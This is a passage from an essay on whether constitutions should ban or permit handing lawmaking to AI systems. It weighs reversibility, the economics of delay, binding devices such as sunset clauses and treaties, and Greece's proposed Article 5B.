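Supporters of a ban can also say that AI resembles the Sirens more than most political subjects do. Given how persuasive Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems to be, present citizens can foresee that a later majority for AI lawmaking might owe its opinion partly to AI. Opponents can reply that Ulysses knew his later judgement would be worse, whereas later voters may judge AI better because they will have decades of experience with something today's voters fear but barely know.

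### A ban and a handover

Suppose a constitution says that only humans may make laws, and a later majority wants an AI system to make some of them. Waldron's objection applies to this ban, but the majority still sits in parliament, can campaign for an amendment, and decides everything else. If the constitution had permanently transferred lawmaking to an AI system, a later majority that objected would have no vote on that or any other law. Jefferson, Holmes and Waldron would probably disagree about the ban, but all three of their arguments count against the permanent transfer.

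A constitution that forbade only those transfers of power that later citizens cannot reverse might satisfy more people than a ban. Parliament could then let an AI system set fishing quotas for four years, and people who admire machines and people who distrust them could both still win next time. But it is hard to decide what citizens can reverse in practice once officials have lost the skills to do the work themselves. The rule might therefore have to require institutions to keep enough trained people to take the work back, and judges would have to decide how many are enough.

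The best case for permanently transferring a decision to an AI system is that the system could hold a society to its own commitments. Politicians may raid a pension fund before an election, and a system they cannot overrule might stop them, whereas an adviser could only object. But central banks suggest that this protection requires far less than a permanent transfer. Governors usually serve fixed terms of several years, which protects them from the government of the day, and the legislature can still change the law that gives the bank its powers.

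### When waiting is worth it

Someone who cares only about results also has a reason to hesitate before an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that postponing the development of a wild area can be worthwhile if people will learn more about its value in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that handing lawmaking to an AI system would bring benefits of 10 a year but carry a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 500. If a year's research would settle whether the danger is real, waiting gives up benefits of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50. On average, the society is 40 better off for waiting. If the danger turns out not to be real, it can hand over lawmaking a year later.

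Research may not settle the matter. Let p be the chance of the loss, L its size, c the yearly cost of waiting, and q the chance that a year's research would reveal the danger if it exists. Leaving aside false alarms, a year's delay is worthwhile if

qpL > c

In the example, delay is worthwhile only if q is above 0.2. If the loss is below 100, even perfect research would not justify the delay. If the society learns nothing by waiting, q is zero, and it has given up 10 to face the same gamble a year later. Waiting more than five years is not worthwhile either, because it would forgo more than the 50 it could save.

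The result depends heavily on the loss being permanent. If people could take the power back after one bad year, having lost 60 instead of 500, the expected loss would be 6. This is less than what they would forgo by waiting, so they should try the system and watch what happens. The same reasoning counts against a ban that nobody can lift, because people would keep forgoing 10 a year even after research had shown there was no danger.

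Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for a real government, and anyone can justify any delay by assuming a large enough loss. Waiting can also do permanent harm, such as deaths that a better health policy would have prevented. So a government that wants a delay should say what it expects to learn and by when.

### How firmly different devices bind

A society can choose how hard it will be for later majorities to reverse its decisions. The devices below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

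| Device | What a later majority must do to escape the limit |
|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Nothing, because the limit lapses unless parliament renews it |
| Ordinary statute | Win one ordinary vote |
| Supermajority rule | Win a larger share of votes, often two thirds, or find a way around the rule |
| Constitutional article | Complete the amendment procedure, which may involve a referendum or a second parliament |
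| Treaty | Give the notice that the treaty requires, and accept other states' reaction |

A supermajority rule in an ordinary statute binds very little. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two thirds of MPs to agree before the House of Commons could call an early election. In October 2019 the government failed to get two thirds, and Parliament then passed a short Act by simple majority that set an election for December.

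Treaties vary more in how hard they are to leave than the table suggests. The five countries that gave notice of leaving the landmine treaty could do so easily under the law. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the United Nations replied that it could not do so without the agreement of every other party. Unlike a domestic rule, a treaty also gives other governments grounds to complain.

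Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on this ban in its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, which held that the German parliament must keep substantial powers. Parliament therefore presumably could not hand its lawmaking to an AI system, even with the two-thirds majorities that amendments need. The Basic Law does, however, allow the German people to adopt an entirely new constitution.

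A sunset clause protects human control much better when it applies to the delegation of decisions to AI than when it applies to a limit meant to last. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a standing army needs repeated approval. A statute could likewise let an AI system decide a class of cases for four years, after which the decisions would return to officials unless parliament voted again. This uses Jefferson's point about expiry to protect human control, and it leaves later majorities free to delegate. It would fail if the officials had lost their skills by the fourth year, because parliament would then have to renew the delegation.

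### The Greek proposal

The Greek government wants to add an article on AI, Article 5B, to the constitution as part of a wide revision that Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced in February 2026. In the English version in AP's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026), AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", with its risks reduced and its advantages realised. The government's lead lawmaker on the revision described the changes as a long-term guardrail.

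Article 5B does not reserve any decisions for humans. An AI system could write all of Greece's laws and arguably comply, provided those laws made people freer and more prosperous, as supporters of AI lawmaking promise they would. A commentary in To Vima goes further, arguing that decisions affecting rights must remain explainable, reviewable and attributable to human authorities. That would be a real limit, though an official who signed an AI system's decision without reading it might still satisfy the requirement that decisions be attributable to human authorities.

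Broad wording can still affect court rulings. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to say that scientific and technological development must serve people, with special protection for brain activity. Two years later its Supreme Court relied on this amendment when it ordered Emotiv, a company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete a former senator's data. Greek judges could use Article 5B similarly, but they would have to decide for themselves what it means for AI to "serve" freedom, and Waldron objects to transferring such decisions to judges.

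The article is not yet law. In the second of two votes, on 16 September 2026, 161 members of the 300-seat parliament supported it, 95 opposed it and 37 voted "present", according to Newsbeast's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*. Greece amends its constitution through two successive parliaments with an election between them. A proposal needs 180 votes in one and 151 in the other, according to Newsit's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The present parliament fell short of 180, so the next one, due to be elected in spring 2027, must reach it and will also settle the final wording.

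The 37 members who voted "present" in the Greek parliament's second vote on constitutional changes may matter most. Fakti.bg's *Гръцкият парламент одобри на второ гласуване предложенията за конституционни промени* reports a Greek broadcaster's comment that such votes signal an intention to decide later, not opposition. If the 37 joined the 161 supporters, the total would be 198, but the election will change the numbers.

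Mareta (2026), in *Greece is revising its constitution*, sees the whole revision as an attempt by the governing party to write its own programme into the constitution, with votes from far-right independents and against the wishes of nearly every other party. Elster came to think this kind of binding was typical. The Greek procedure offers some protection, because the government could not entrench anything with its own majority and now has to face the voters and probably win over some of its opponents. But the constitution forbids another revision for five years after one is completed. If the next parliament adopts Article 5B as it stands, Greeks who want a constitutional rule that reserves decisions for humans will have to wait at least five years.
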